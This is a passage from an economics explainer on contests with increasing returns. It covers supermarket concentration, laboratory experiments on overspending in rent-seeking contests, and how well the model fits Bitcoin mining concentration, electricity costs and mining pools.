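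Ellickson's *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* uses data on individual stores and divides nearly the whole United States into 51 markets. Four to six firms made most of the sales in each market, regardless of its size. Larger markets had more firms in total, but the additional firms ran low-quality stores. *Supermarkets as a Natural Oligopoly*, also by Ellickson, finds that store quality rises with market size. A larger market thus brought better supermarkets rather than more major competitors. This resembles a contest in which a few participants with increasing returns compete alongside many small ones with constant returns.

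*Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares newspapers with restaurants across American cities. A newspaper pays for better reporting once, however many copies it sells, while a restaurant pays for better ingredients and service with every meal. In larger cities, newspapers were better on average, but the market did not split into many small papers. Restaurants there offered a wider range of quality, and each kept a small market share. The contrast suggests that spending on quality limits the number of firms only when that spending does not rise with sales.

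Studies elsewhere have found similar patterns. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) finds that concentration in Chilean supermarkets does not vary with market size, but falls as the market grows in types of retail where advertising and similar spending matter less. *Innovation and Market Structure* (Marín and Siotis, 2002) reports strong support for Sutton's theory in the chemical industry, including his 1998 version, which covers research spending.

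These studies support the idea that growth in the value of a market can lead to heavier spending by a few firms instead of entry by many. They do not estimate α, and total sales in a market differ from a fixed prize because a firm's spending on quality can increase them.

### A few participants can spend the whole prize

Total profit, as derived earlier, is V·(1 − α(1 − HHI)). Participants spend the rest of the prize, so

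dissipation = α(1 − HHI)

In a proportional contest, α is one and total profit equals the HHI, so a concentrated contest is always profitable. At higher exponents, a contest can be concentrated without being profitable.

| Exponent α | Equal active participants | HHI | Total spending | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 5 | 0.20 | 88% | 12% |
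| 1.1 | 11 | 0.091 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 5 | 0.20 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |

Two participants at α = 2 spend more in total than twenty in a proportional contest (α = 1). Five equal participants always have an HHI of 0.20, but their combined profit may be a fifth of the prize or zero, depending on α. One therefore cannot infer profit from concentration without knowing α.

Cornes and Hartley also find that when identical participants settle on the equilibrium with the most active participants, they together spend at least 1 − 1/m² of the prize, where m is the number active. This minimum is never below 75%, and it is about 94% with four active participants. Total spending can be lower in equilibria with fewer active participants.

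When costs differ, a higher exponent can reduce total profit while increasing the leader's. In the earlier example of one participant with a unit cost of 0.8 and ten with a cost of 1, raising α from 1 to 1.1 makes the contest more concentrated and, in the equilibrium with the most participants, lowers total profit from 12.2% of the prize to 10.6%. The low-cost participant's profit rises from 6.7% to 10.5%, while the seven others who remain make almost nothing.

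### The exponent that maximises spending

An organiser may want participants to spend as much as possible. If n equal participants are all active, they spend α(n − 1)/n of the prize in total. This rises with α until it reaches 100%, when

α = n/(n − 1)

The exponent that maximizes total spending is therefore 2 for two participants, 1.5 for three, 1.25 for five and 1.1 for eleven. At any higher exponent, they cannot all invest definite amounts without someone making a loss. For example, with five participants and an exponent of 1.3, at most four are active in a pure equilibrium, and they spend 97.5% of the prize.

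The formula assumes that everyone takes part, but the organiser may not be able to ensure this. Eleven participants in a proportional contest together spend 91% of the prize's value. Raising the exponent to 1.1 increases this to 100% if all eleven stay active, but reduces it to 88% if only five take part in equilibrium. An exponent of 2 avoids this uncertainty when participants are identical, since any two of them will together spend the prize's full value.

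A high exponent can reduce spending rather than raise it when participants' costs are unequal. Suppose one of two participants has a fifth of the other's unit cost. Together they spend 28% of the prize in a proportional contest but only 20% on average at an exponent of 2, because the weaker participant often stays out and the stronger one has less need to spend. An organiser who cannot handicap the stronger participant may therefore do better with a lower exponent.

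Whether high spending is desirable depends on what it produces. The sponsor of a research prize may value all the experiments that participants pay for, including the losers'. When firms lobby for a monopoly, their spending mostly decides who gets it, so society would be better off if they spent less. Lowering the exponent reduces spending if the number of participants is fixed. At α = 0.5, five equal participants spend 40% of the prize in total, compared with 80% in a proportional contest.

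However, a lower exponent also attracts more entrants. Cornes and Hartley's 2002 paper shows that when entry is cheap, entry costs can use up everything participants save on competing. Suppose the prize is 10,000 times the entry cost. In a proportional contest, 100 participants enter, spending 99% of the prize on competing and 1% on entry. At α = 0.5, 5,000 enter, spending half the prize on competing and the other half on entry.

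This is wasteful if entry uses real resources, such as the time needed to prepare an application, but a fee paid to the organiser is only a transfer. A high fee could then reduce waste by limiting entry, since two participants in a proportional contest spend only half the prize on competing. It would also leave the organiser with fewer participants to choose from.

### When increasing returns run out

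The fixed limit on the number of participants depends on α staying above one at every level of investment. In practice, economies of scale may run out, for example when a factory reaches its most efficient size or a buyer already gets the largest available discount.

Suppose that a participant's score per dollar rises with investment up to $10 million, with α = 1.1, and stays constant beyond that. The next table gives the number of identical participants who can be active, assuming plenty of potential entrants and no entry fee.

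| Prize | Active participants | Each one's investment |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5 to 11 | $4.5 million to $8.8 million |
| $200 million | 19 or 20 | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 99 or 100 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 999 or 1,000 | $10 million |

With a prize of $50 million, nobody invests enough to exhaust the increasing returns, so the usual limits apply. Once the prize reaches $120 million, a twelfth participant of the efficient size can enter, and the number of participants then grows in proportion to the prize.

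With a prize of $1 billion and 100 active participants, each spends $10 million and breaks even. If one of them invested only $5 million, it would receive about $4.7 million, because it would be too small to be efficient. If it invested $20 million, it would receive about $19.8 million, because growing further would not improve its score per dollar and would reduce the reward for each unit of score. Neither change is profitable, so they all stay at the efficient size.

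So a small prize can support only a few participants, while a much larger one supports hundreds under the same rules and technology. Predicting how many will be active requires knowing both the exponent and the size of investment, relative to the prize, at which increasing returns end.

That size may be larger than a single factory or shop. Ellickson suggests that supermarket chains benefit from information technology and distribution systems that serve many stores. A chain could therefore keep benefiting from growth after each store had reached an efficient size, so economies of scale in a single store would be a poor guide to how many chains a market can support.

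How the number of participants changes as a prize grows gives some evidence about which limit applies. With identical participants, the number stays within the same range if α remains above one. It grows with the square root of the prize if rewards are proportional and entry has a fixed cost, and in direct proportion to the prize if increasing returns have run out at a common efficient size. Ellickson describes earlier research on isolated rural markets in which the number of firms grew more slowly than the market until three to five had entered, and then in proportion to it. This is closer to the last pattern, but price competition could also explain it if the first few entrants push prices down, so that each needs more customers than the one before, and later entrants have little further effect on prices.

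## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

In laboratory contests, people usually spend much more than the theory predicts when the exponent α is one, but about the predicted amount when two of them compete in an all-pay auction. Spending is still higher in the auction, but by less than the theory predicts. Experimenters have paid far less attention to the predictions that increasing returns drive some participants out and allow several equilibria.

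Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments because spending is hard to observe elsewhere. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) point out in *Experimental Research on Contests* that researchers may see only the outcome of wars, patent races and lobbying.

### Does spending rise with the exponent?

Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory version of Tullock's contest in 1989 and compared exponents of 1 and 3. Subjects competed in pairs for $8, with a new opponent each round. At an exponent of 1, the theory predicts that each subject would spend $2. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that they spent significantly more on average and that individual spending varied widely.

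In their test at an exponent of 3, Millner and Pratt wrongly compared behaviour with a pure equilibrium, which does not exist when the exponent is above 2. The usual condition for the best investment would give $6 each, whereas participants in the mixed equilibrium spend $4 on average. Shogren and Baik (1991), in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets*, overlooked the mixed equilibrium and so objected that the test had no valid benchmark. They also repeated the test at an exponent of 1, gave subjects a table of expected payoffs, and found behaviour consistent with equilibrium.

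Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, criticise the designs of two other experiments. Millner and Pratt let subjects decide one after another within a time limit, although the theory assumes simultaneous choices. Shogren and Baik had only ten pairs of subjects, and each subject faced the same opponent throughout, so they could learn to cooperate by spending less. A third experiment, by Davis and Reilly, compared proportional contests with all-pay auctions in groups of four. Subjects spent more than predicted in both, and more in the auctions than in the proportional contests. Potters and colleagues object that limits on subjects' cash altered the equilibrium, and that an all-pay auction with four bidders has many equilibria.

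In their own experiment, subjects competed in pairs, with a new opponent in each of 30 rounds. Each subject received 15 points per round and could spend any whole number of them trying to win a prize of 13 points. One group played a proportional contest and the other an all-pay auction.

| | Proportional contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 66 | 50 |
| Predicted average spending per person | 3 | 6 |
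| Observed, all rounds | 5.05 | 5.96 |
| Observed, last ten rounds | 4.50 | 5.87 |
| Pairs predicted to spend more than the prize | 0% | 39% |
| Pairs that did, all rounds | 21% | 38% |

In theory, the all-pay auction should have doubled spending relative to the proportional contest, but it raised spending by only 18% overall and 30% in the last ten rounds. The direction of the effect was fairly consistent across sessions. Pairing each of the four auction sessions with each of the five proportional sessions gives 20 comparisons, and average spending in the last ten rounds was higher in the auction in 19 of them.

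The auction result supports the mixed equilibrium as a description of the group but not of most individuals. The average and spread of bids were close to the prediction, but for 43 of the 50 subjects, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the subject chose every amount from 0 to 12 equally often. According to the 2024 survey by Chowdhury and colleagues, bids in all-pay auctions tend to cluster at the high and low ends of the range, and overspending is common when there are more than two bidders.

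A higher exponent does not always raise more money. Duffy and Matros (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions Versus Lotteries as Provisional Fixed-Prize Fundraising Mechanisms*, study fundraisers that go ahead only if contributions cover the prize. They find that lotteries in such fundraisers fund more of a public good than all-pay auctions in some cases where participants have large budgets relative to the prize.

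### Changing the cost curve

Experimenters can also change the exponent by changing the cost of tickets. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments* (Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, 2014), 144 students competed in groups of four for a prize of 80 francs, the experiment's currency. Half paid one franc per ticket. The other half paid e²/30 francs for e tickets, so each extra ticket cost more than the last. By the substitution described earlier, this gives an exponent of 0.5 on money spent. Some groups held a lottery for the whole prize, while others divided it in proportion to tickets.

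The theory predicts that each subject will buy 15 tickets in all four versions, spending 15 francs when unit costs are constant and 7.5 francs when they rise. Each row below covers 36 subjects.

| How the prize was awarded | Exponent | Predicted spending per person | Mean observed | Median observed | Group's total as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1 | 15 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 131% |
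| Divided | 1 | 15 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 115% |
| Lottery | 0.5 | 7.5 | 39.4 | 22.5 | 197% |
| Divided | 0.5 | 7.5 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 65% |

In theory, the lower exponent should have halved spending. Spending fell by 44% when subjects divided the prize, but rose by half when they competed in a lottery. A few very large purchases account for much of that rise, because the cost grows with the square of the number of tickets, but median spending in the lottery did not fall either.

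Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that rising unit costs in the lottery deterred very large purchases but made small ones cheap enough to attract people who would otherwise have stayed out. Alternatively, subjects may have thought in tickets rather than money. They bought 26.2 tickets on average with constant costs and 29.0 with rising costs, a small change given how much the total costs differed. A cost curve and an exponent are interchangeable in the theory, but people may respond to them differently.

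Costs might also explain why overspending differs between types of contest. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) finds less overspending in tournaments where the best performance wins and performance is effort plus luck. The 2014 study suggests rising unit costs as a reason, since experiments on such tournaments typically use them. Its own lottery result fits this explanation poorly, because those contests also had a single winner and rising costs, yet subjects spent five times the predicted amount.

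### Why people overspend

Sheremeta's 2013 survey covers 30 experiments on proportional contests between identical participants. Subjects spent significantly more than predicted in 28 of them, and the median excess was 72%. In several studies, they lost money on average.

The excess grows with the number of participants. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% in pairs, 61% in groups of four and 230% in groups of nine, which together spent almost three times the value of the prize. Sheremeta also found more overspending where subjects had larger budgets relative to the prize. However, in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) report that a pooled analysis of the 30 experiments shows the excess rising and then falling as relative budgets grow.

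One explanation is that people make mistakes. Someone who picks at random spends half the budget on average, which is usually more than the equilibrium amount in a proportional contest. In larger groups the equilibrium amount per person is smaller, so the same random choices exceed it by a larger percentage. Potters and colleagues add that random choices between 0 and 12 would leave average spending in their all-pay auction unchanged, because the predicted average is already in the middle of that range. However, mistakes would have to be very common to explain the results. About two thirds of choices in their proportional contest would have had to be random to produce the observed average, if all the others had been 3.

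Sheremeta tested whether mistakes explain subjects' spending by changing their budgets. Groups of four competed for a prize of 120, with an equilibrium spending of 22.5 each. Subjects spent 29.3 on average with a budget of 60, and 21.0 with a budget of 40. Random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The results fit the mistakes explanation, although subjects with larger budgets may also have spent more because they felt richer.

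Mistakes cannot fully explain how people behave in these experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues fitted a model that allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose more profitable options more often, but not always. It described behaviour well when subjects divided the prize, but less well when they competed in a lottery. In the lottery with rising costs, the model predicted that the most common purchase would be below 15 tickets, but most people bought between 20 and 30.

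People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. After 30 rounds of an ordinary contest, Sheremeta asked subjects to bid for a prize of zero, and told them they would have to pay their bids and would receive nothing for winning. More than 40% still spent money. Those who spent more on the worthless prize had also tended to spend more on the real one, with a modest correlation of 0.31.

Yet the joy of winning does not explain spending in both of the contests that Potters and colleagues compared. To explain average spending of 5.05 points in the proportional contest, winning would have to be worth about 7 points on top of the 13-point prize. The same 7 points would have raised average spending in the all-pay auction to about 10, but subjects spent an average of 5.96.

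A concern for **relative payoffs** runs into the same difficulty, and also predicts the wrong effect of group size. If each participant maximises the gap between their own profit and the average profit of their rivals, identical participants in a proportional contest together spend the full value of the prize, whatever their number. That is 100% more than the usual prediction for two participants, 33% more for four and 12.5% more for nine, so the excess should shrink as groups get larger, but in the experiment by Lim and colleagues it grew.

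The format of the contest probably matters as well. In a lottery, the result of a bid depends partly on luck, so subjects are slow to learn which bids are sensible. Dividing the prize removes that noise, but also the risk and the clear winner. The 2014 experiment cannot separate these effects.

People do not overspend in every experiment. In *Efficient Rent-Seeking in Experiment*, Vogt, Weimann and Yang (1997) found that people in an open-ended contest learned to reach the efficient outcome, in which little is wasted on competing, across several group sizes and designs. Sheremeta (2018) concludes that most predictions about the direction of change hold in the laboratory, although the predicted amounts do not.

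### Do some participants drop out?

Experiments with unequal participants often find that the weaker ones reduce their spending, which the 2024 survey calls the discouragement effect. But this also happens in proportional contests, and participants can spend less without leaving the contest. The theory predicts a sudden drop from a substantial investment to none only when returns are increasing.

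The experiments described above were not designed to detect that jump. Subjects do sometimes stay out, but for other reasons. In the 2014 lottery with an exponent of 1, where everyone should have bought 15 tickets, 8 of the 36 subjects bought less than one ticket in a typical late round. This was close to their most profitable choice, because the best response to three rivals who each spend the observed average of 26.2 francs is to spend less than one franc. Rivals' spending varied from round to round, so a slightly larger bid may sometimes have been more profitable, but overspending by rivals can drive people out of a contest even without increasing returns. A test of the theory would therefore need a comparison group playing at an exponent of 1.

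### Do groups settle on one of several equilibria?

There is even less evidence on this. According to the 2024 survey, experimenters most often choose an exponent of 1, where the theory predicts a single equilibrium. Millner and Pratt compared exponents of 1 and 3, and Potters and colleagues compared an exponent of 1 with an all-pay auction, so neither tested the range between 1 and 2, where several pure equilibria are possible. Both also used pairs, which have only one equilibrium at any exponent. Davis and Reilly's auctions with four bidders did have several equilibria, but the bidders spent more than they would in any of these equilibria.

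A simple test would use groups of three with an exponent of 1.5. In theory, either all three should spend 33.3% of the prize each, or two should spend 37.5% each and the third nothing. Ordinary overspending could easily hide the difference between 33.3% and 37.5%, so the number of subjects who spend anything would be more informative than how much each one spends.

The groups would also have to keep the same members. Millner and Pratt, Potters and colleagues, and the 2014 experiment all changed the groups every round, which prevents collusion but also prevents members from learning who usually stays out. In a real industry, rivals know one another's history, and that knowledge may determine which equilibrium they reach.

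### Would overspending increase concentration?

When active participants overspend, they make it harder for others to enter. At an exponent of 1.1, a pure equilibrium has at least five active participants if all are identical. But three could keep everyone else out by each spending 27% of the prize, which is 11% more than they would spend if nobody else could enter. Each would still make a profit of 6% of the prize. Two could keep everyone else out by overspending by 43%, and each would make a profit of 11% of the prize. Overspending by 11% or 43% is well within the range that experimenters observe in proportional contests.

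The theory assumes that outsiders stay away when they cannot make a profit, but laboratory subjects often keep spending at a loss. In three of the four versions of the 2014 experiment, the average participant could expect to lose money, and spending declined only modestly over 30 rounds. If participants who are losing money stay in a contest with increasing returns, the number of active participants can exceed the cap of α/(α − 1), and the prize is less concentrated than predicted.

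Experiments probably exaggerate this persistence because experimenters cover the losses. The 2014 study gave each subject £15 to cover them, whereas a firm that loses money every month eventually runs out. Overspending is therefore more likely to increase concentration when participants bear their own losses for years.

Differences between people can also make shares unequal. In the 2014 lottery with constant unit costs, the standard deviation of subjects' typical purchases was between 18 and 24 tickets in each session, although all subjects had the same costs and the theory predicted that each would buy 15. A higher exponent would magnify such differences. Unequal shares among participants with equal costs are therefore weak evidence of increasing returns, unless the participants with larger shares also earn more per unit invested.

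## Does Bitcoin mining fit the model?

Bitcoin mining closely matches the contest model, with rewards very nearly proportional to computing power. Large miners have some cost advantages, but much smaller ones operate alongside them, so a single exponent well above one cannot describe the whole industry. Differences in electricity costs, together with limits on each miner's supply of cheap power, fit the evidence better.

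Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central authority to keep its accounts. Miners keep them by adding transactions to a shared record in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner must solve a puzzle that computers can solve only by guessing. The first to succeed receives new bitcoin and the fees users attached to their transactions. Every guess has the same chance, so a miner's chance of winning a block is its share of the network's hash rate, the number of guesses per second. The puzzle gets harder when miners add machines and easier when they remove them, which keeps the average interval between blocks near ten minutes. Adding machines therefore wins a miner a larger share of the rewards without increasing the total.

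If every guess cost the same, α would be one. Increasing returns can arise only if large miners pay less per guess or win more blocks than their share of the guesses.

### Possible sources of increasing returns

Miners use chips that do nothing but guess solutions to the puzzle. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) estimates that about 40% of mining costs come from owning the machines and about 60% from running them, mainly electricity. A 10% discount on hardware would therefore lower total costs by about 4%. Actual discounts are hard to measure because, according to *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021), manufacturers usually negotiate large orders privately. The paper also cites a survey in which small miners worried far more than large ones about lacking the capital to replace old machines.

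Suppose every tenfold increase in size lowered total unit costs by 4%. By the conversion described earlier, the exponent would be about 1.018, which allows at most 56 miners. If it took a thousandfold increase to lower unit costs by 4%, the exponent would be about 1.006 and the maximum would be 169 miners.

Electricity offers larger savings. According to Kılıç and Akar's figures for July to October 2026, a petahash per second of computing power (10^15 guesses per second) earned $35.80 a day and drew about 18 kilowatts, including cooling. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a standard assumption for large miners, that electricity costs about $22 a day. At a little over 8 cents, it would use up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for the machines. A household that pays 15 cents therefore loses money with typical machines, while a company with a wholesale contract can make a profit. But a company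 that already buys at wholesale prices may gain little by doubling in size.

Large miners can also spread staff costs over more machines. In *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools*, Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard (2025) work out the budget of a small commercial mine in France with 800 machines and 0.005% of the network's hash rate. Each month it would spend about €276,000 on electricity, €40,000 on wages and €4,000 on rent, and earn only €54,000.

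Expensive power and inefficient machines explain most of this loss, but fixing both would not make the mine profitable. With the most efficient machine that Kılıç and Akar mention, and power at 5 cents, electricity would cost about €21,000 a month and the mine would still lose about €11,000 before paying for its machines. If the same staff could look after ten times as many machines, the mine would have about €254,000 a month left to pay for them.

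Large miners also lose a smaller share of their blocks. When two miners solve the puzzle at almost the same time, the network keeps only one of their blocks, and whoever finds the next block decides which. Arnosti and Weinberg pointed out in 2018 that a large miner is more likely to find that next block, and will attach it to its own earlier block.

This advantage is small if collisions are rare. If a tiny miner's block has a 1% chance of colliding with another, and the remaining miners are equally likely to back either block, the tiny miner loses about 0.5% of its blocks. A miner with 20% of the hash rate loses about 0.32%, because it never collides with itself and settles some ties in its own favour. A difference of this size between miners with 0.1% and 20% of the hash rate would add less than 0.001 to the exponent. Small miners can also reduce their losses by joining a pool, since pools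 typically have better network connections.

A large miner could go further and keep a new block secret. While the others search for a block to follow the last public one, the secretive miner is already working on the next. If it gets two blocks ahead, it can publish them at a moment that makes the others' recent work worthless. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, restate a result by Eyal and Sirer about when this pays. If the other miners back the secretive miner's block in a fraction g of ties, it gains from this strategy when its share of the hash rate exceeds

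(1 − g)/(3 − 2g)

Withholding blocks becomes profitable above 25% of the hash rate if ties split evenly, and above 33% if the secretive miner always loses them. Arnosti and Weinberg gave the example of a miner who earns 11% of the rewards with 10% of the hash rate, though they said the numbers were not exact. By this formula, such a miner would gain only if the others backed its block in more than seven eighths of ties. Mueller-Frank and colleagues report little sign of withholding on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years, although other researchers have found evidence of it in smaller currencies such as Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. Mueller-Frank and colleagues also design a response by miners that makes withholding unprofitable for anyone with less than half of the hash rate.

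Larger miners could gain a further advantage in future if fees come to make up much of the reward. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, find that miners may then switch off just after each block, when few transactions are waiting, and that they have an incentive to merge. In mid-2026, however, fees made up less than 1% of mining revenue, and in Kılıç and Akar's model miners do not switch off at that level.

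### What stops the largest miners from growing

In the proportional model, miners can buy as much power as they like at a constant price. Capponi and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because miners depend on supply contracts that cap how much they can buy. They represent the cap by adding a cost that grows with the square of a miner's hash rate, so each extra machine costs more to run than the last, which is the opposite of economies of scale.

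They calibrate their model to Bitcoin data from January 2020 to April 2021, with a reward of $20 million a day and twenty miners whose unit costs are evenly spaced, the highest nearly five times the lowest. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to these figures, before any investment in new hardware.

| | No capacity limits | Capacity limits | Capacity limits, reward halved |
|---|---|---|---|
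| Active miners | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| Largest miner's share | 42% | 10% | 12.5% |
| HHI | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Without capacity limits, the four miners with the lowest costs drive out all the others, and halving the reward changes nobody's share. With limits, the lowest-cost miners cannot expand enough to drive out the rest. A lower reward then shuts down the least efficient miners and makes the industry more concentrated.

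There is some evidence for this pattern. Capponi and colleagues cite reports that many small Chinese miners closed after May 2020, when the number of new bitcoin per block fell by half, as it does about every four years. They also find that the network's hash rate responds less than proportionally to changes in the reward, as capacity limits would imply. But they chose the strength of the limits in their calibration so that all twenty miners would at least break even, so the calibration is not evidence that the limits are strong.

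New hardware can also help small miners catch up, since those with the least efficient machines save the most by replacing them. According to the abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, investment spreads mining more widely unless larger miners have a significant advantage in acquiring new hardware.

A power contract limits a company less than it limits a site, because the company can open other sites. Capponi and colleagues argue that existing miners have no inherent advantage over newcomers in opening sites, because doubling the hash rate only doubles the expected reward. This argument doesn't account for costs, and a large company may still be able to borrow more cheaply or get its machines sooner.

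### Owners, pools and manufacturers

Mining can be concentrated in who owns the machines, who makes them, or which pools miners work through. The table lists estimates that Arnosti and Weinberg cite in their two papers. The last column gives the lowest HHI consistent with each estimate, assuming that the largest firms are equal in size and all others are tiny.

| Layer | Estimate | Date | Lowest possible HHI |
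|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Eleven large miners control over half of the hash rate | 2017 | 0.02 |
| Pools | Six pools find over three quarters of blocks | November 2018 | 0.09 |
| Pools | Four pools find over half of blocks | March 2021 | 0.06 |
| Manufacture | One company, Bitmain, made about 75% of the machines | 2018 | 0.56 |

These figures predate China's ban on mining later in 2021, which pushed many miners abroad, so they are a poor guide to who controls mining now. The ownership estimate was uncertain even at the time, because miners often hide how much they own. Capponi and colleagues say the eleven account for half of professional mining, not half of all mining, and argue that ownership is less concentrated than people commonly suggest.

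Pools exist because a small miner working alone has a very irregular income. The French mine would find a block only about once every four and a half months. Members of a pool combine their computing power and send the operator solutions to an easier version of the puzzle, which show how much work each member has done. In the common pay-per-share system, the operator pays a fixed amount for each of these solutions and bears the risk that the pool will go a long time without finding a block.

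A mining pool's operator does not own the members' machines, and members can leave or divide their machines among several pools. A pool with a quarter of the hash rate may therefore combine machines from thousands of owners. Pool figures can also hide concentration, because one owner can use several pools and one company can control several. Arnosti and Weinberg note in their 2022 article that Bitmain owned two pools and was the only investor in a third.

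In *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, Cong, He and Li find that larger pools charge higher fees, attract disproportionately few miners and grow more slowly. Pools also give small miners a steady income, which removes one of the advantages of being a large miner. A miner with 0.005% of the hash rate can earn close to 0.005% of the rewards every month, minus a fee.

Concentrated manufacturing has a different cause. Miners buy whichever machine lets them mine most cheaply, so the most efficient manufacturer can capture the whole market by charging slightly less than the next-best manufacturer could. Arnosti and Weinberg show that this manufacturer will usually sell to rival miners even if it also mines, because another manufacturer would sell to them if it refused.

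Sales of mining hardware between miners can make mining itself less concentrated. In one example, three miners can each build hardware of different quality. If none of them sells machines, the best-equipped miner gets 67% of the rewards, the second gets 33% and the third stays out. If the best-equipped miner sells machines to the others, the shares become 64%, 27% and 9%. Miners who all use the same hardware can still differ in what they pay for electricity.

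### What the smallest miners reveal

An active miner with share s has an exponent of at most 1/(1 − s). This limit is lower for smaller shares, so if all miners have the same exponent, the smallest profitable miner sets the tightest limit on it.

| Smallest profitable miner's share | Highest possible exponent | Most that a tenfold increase in size can save per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | 1.014 | 3.1% |
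| 0.1% | 1.001 | 0.23% |
| 0.005% | 1.00005 | 0.01% |

The first row comes from the 2017 survey behind the ownership estimate. It covered 48 mining organisations, eleven of which together had more than half of the hash rate. The other 37 shared less than half, so the smallest had at most 1.35%. If all 48 were profitable, the exponent was at most 1.014. An exponent of 1.1 would allow at most eleven active miners, far fewer than the 48 in the survey.

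A miner with a 0.1% share is still a substantial business. At mid-2026 revenue, it would earn about $12 million a year and draw about 16 megawatts. If even one such company covers all its costs, a common exponent of 1.01 is too high.

But small miners can survive for reasons the formula leaves out. Many have already paid for their machines and will keep running them as long as revenue covers the electricity, even if they will never replace them. Owning the machines makes up about 40% of total costs, so a miner could stay active for years while making a loss overall. The test should therefore count only small miners who keep buying new machines.

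Increasing returns may also stop above a certain size. A site with a handful of machines needs almost as many technicians as one with several hundred, but a company with ten large sites may not have lower unit costs than a company with five. Total mining revenue was about $12 billion a year in mid-2026. If economies of scale ended at an annual spending of $10 million, the industry could support about 1,200 miners of that size, however strong the economies were below it.

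Some small miners can get unusually cheap power in small amounts, for example from an underused hydroelectric plant. Suppose that α = 1.1 and eleven large miners share the rewards equally. A miner with a hundredth of the investment of a large one would earn 37% less per unit invested, so it would normally lose money. Nearly free electricity could make up the difference, since electricity accounts for most of the cost of mining. A miner with such low costs would ordinarily grow to at least the minimum share, but the plant's output limits its size. The minimum share applies only to participants who can choose their own size.

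Other miners do not need to make a profit. Some want to support the network, use the heat from the machines, or gamble on finding a block alone (a block was worth about $228,000 in mid-2026). Some governments mine too. We can infer little about costs from the presence of these miners.

The survival of small miners is therefore strong evidence against a model in which the same exponent, well above one, applies to every miner, but it does not rule out economies of scale up to a certain size. It also does not show that a small company could enter today, pay ordinary prices for power and machines, and remain profitable.

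### Cost differences as the rival explanation

Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) model only unequal costs, but in a note they list reasons to expect economies of scale, including the fixed cost of a data centre, bulk discounts and gains from breaking the mining rules. They argue that these would add to the concentration that unequal costs already produce.

Even with proportional rewards, small differences in electricity prices are enough to make mining very concentrated. If electricity accounts for 60% of costs at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a miner who pays 4 cents has total costs 12% lower. By the earlier share formula, that miner must have at least 12% of the rewards if any miner who pays 5 cents is active. A miner who pays 3 cents must have at least 24%.

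The older ownership figures are lower than this. Bitmain's own machines earned 6.2% of global mining revenue in 2017. The eleven large miners in the survey held about 5% each on average, if their combined share was not much more than half. Power prices vary widely between regions, so unequal costs alone would be expected to produce more concentration than these figures suggest. Capacity limits could explain the difference, because a miner with very cheap power may be unable to get enough of it to dominate. Increasing returns would then not be needed to explain why a few miners are large.

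The two explanations can still be hard to separate, because large miners may get cheap power partly by being large. A direct test would compare miners of different sizes who use similar machines in the same region. If the larger ones paid less per guess, the difference would measure economies of scale.

Changes in the reward offer another test of the model. With a constant exponent above one and no capacity limits, a lower reward would make every miner invest less but would not change the range of possible numbers of active miners. The closures after the 2020 halving fit a model with capacity limits better. They would also fit a proportional contest with fixed costs, in which a smaller prize supports fewer participants.

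### The break-even cost and electricity use

Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) estimate the break-even cost by dividing the network's revenue by the number of guesses, which requires no information about individual miners. The table shows the same calculation with Kılıç and Akar's more recent figures. An exahash is 10^18 guesses.

| | 13 October 2020 | 11 July to 3 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $11.6 million | $32.8 million |
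| Hash rate (exahashes per second) | 144 | 915 |
| Break-even cost per exahash | $0.93 | $0.41 |
| Unit cost of a miner with a 10% share | $0.84 | $0.37 |

Revenue nearly tripled between the two dates, but the hash rate rose more than sixfold, so each guess earned less than half as much. More efficient machines allowed miners to expand this far. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity cost about $0.25 per exahash in 2026, which left about $0.16 for machines, other costs and profit. The last row assumes proportional rewards and no capacity limits. With capacity limits, a miner with a 10% share could have much lower average costs.

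Researchers can estimate Bitcoin's electricity use from miners' total revenue. The website Digiconomist assumes that miners' costs equal their revenue, multiplies that revenue by the fraction of costs spent on electricity, and divides by the price of electricity. With annual revenue of $12 billion, a fraction of 60% and a price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the method gives 144 terawatt-hours a year. Kılıç and Akar's figures for the power that machines draw imply 140 to 147. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because their 60% estimate rests partly on the same data about power use.

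Arnosti and Weinberg object that the method ignores profit. In the proportional model, total profit as a fraction of revenue equals the HHI, so they suggest multiplying revenue by one minus the HHI. An HHI of 0.02 would lower the estimate from 144 to about 141 terawatt-hours, and an HHI of 0.1 to 129. The assumed price of electricity matters more, since the estimate falls from 180 terawatt-hours at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to 120 at 6 cents.

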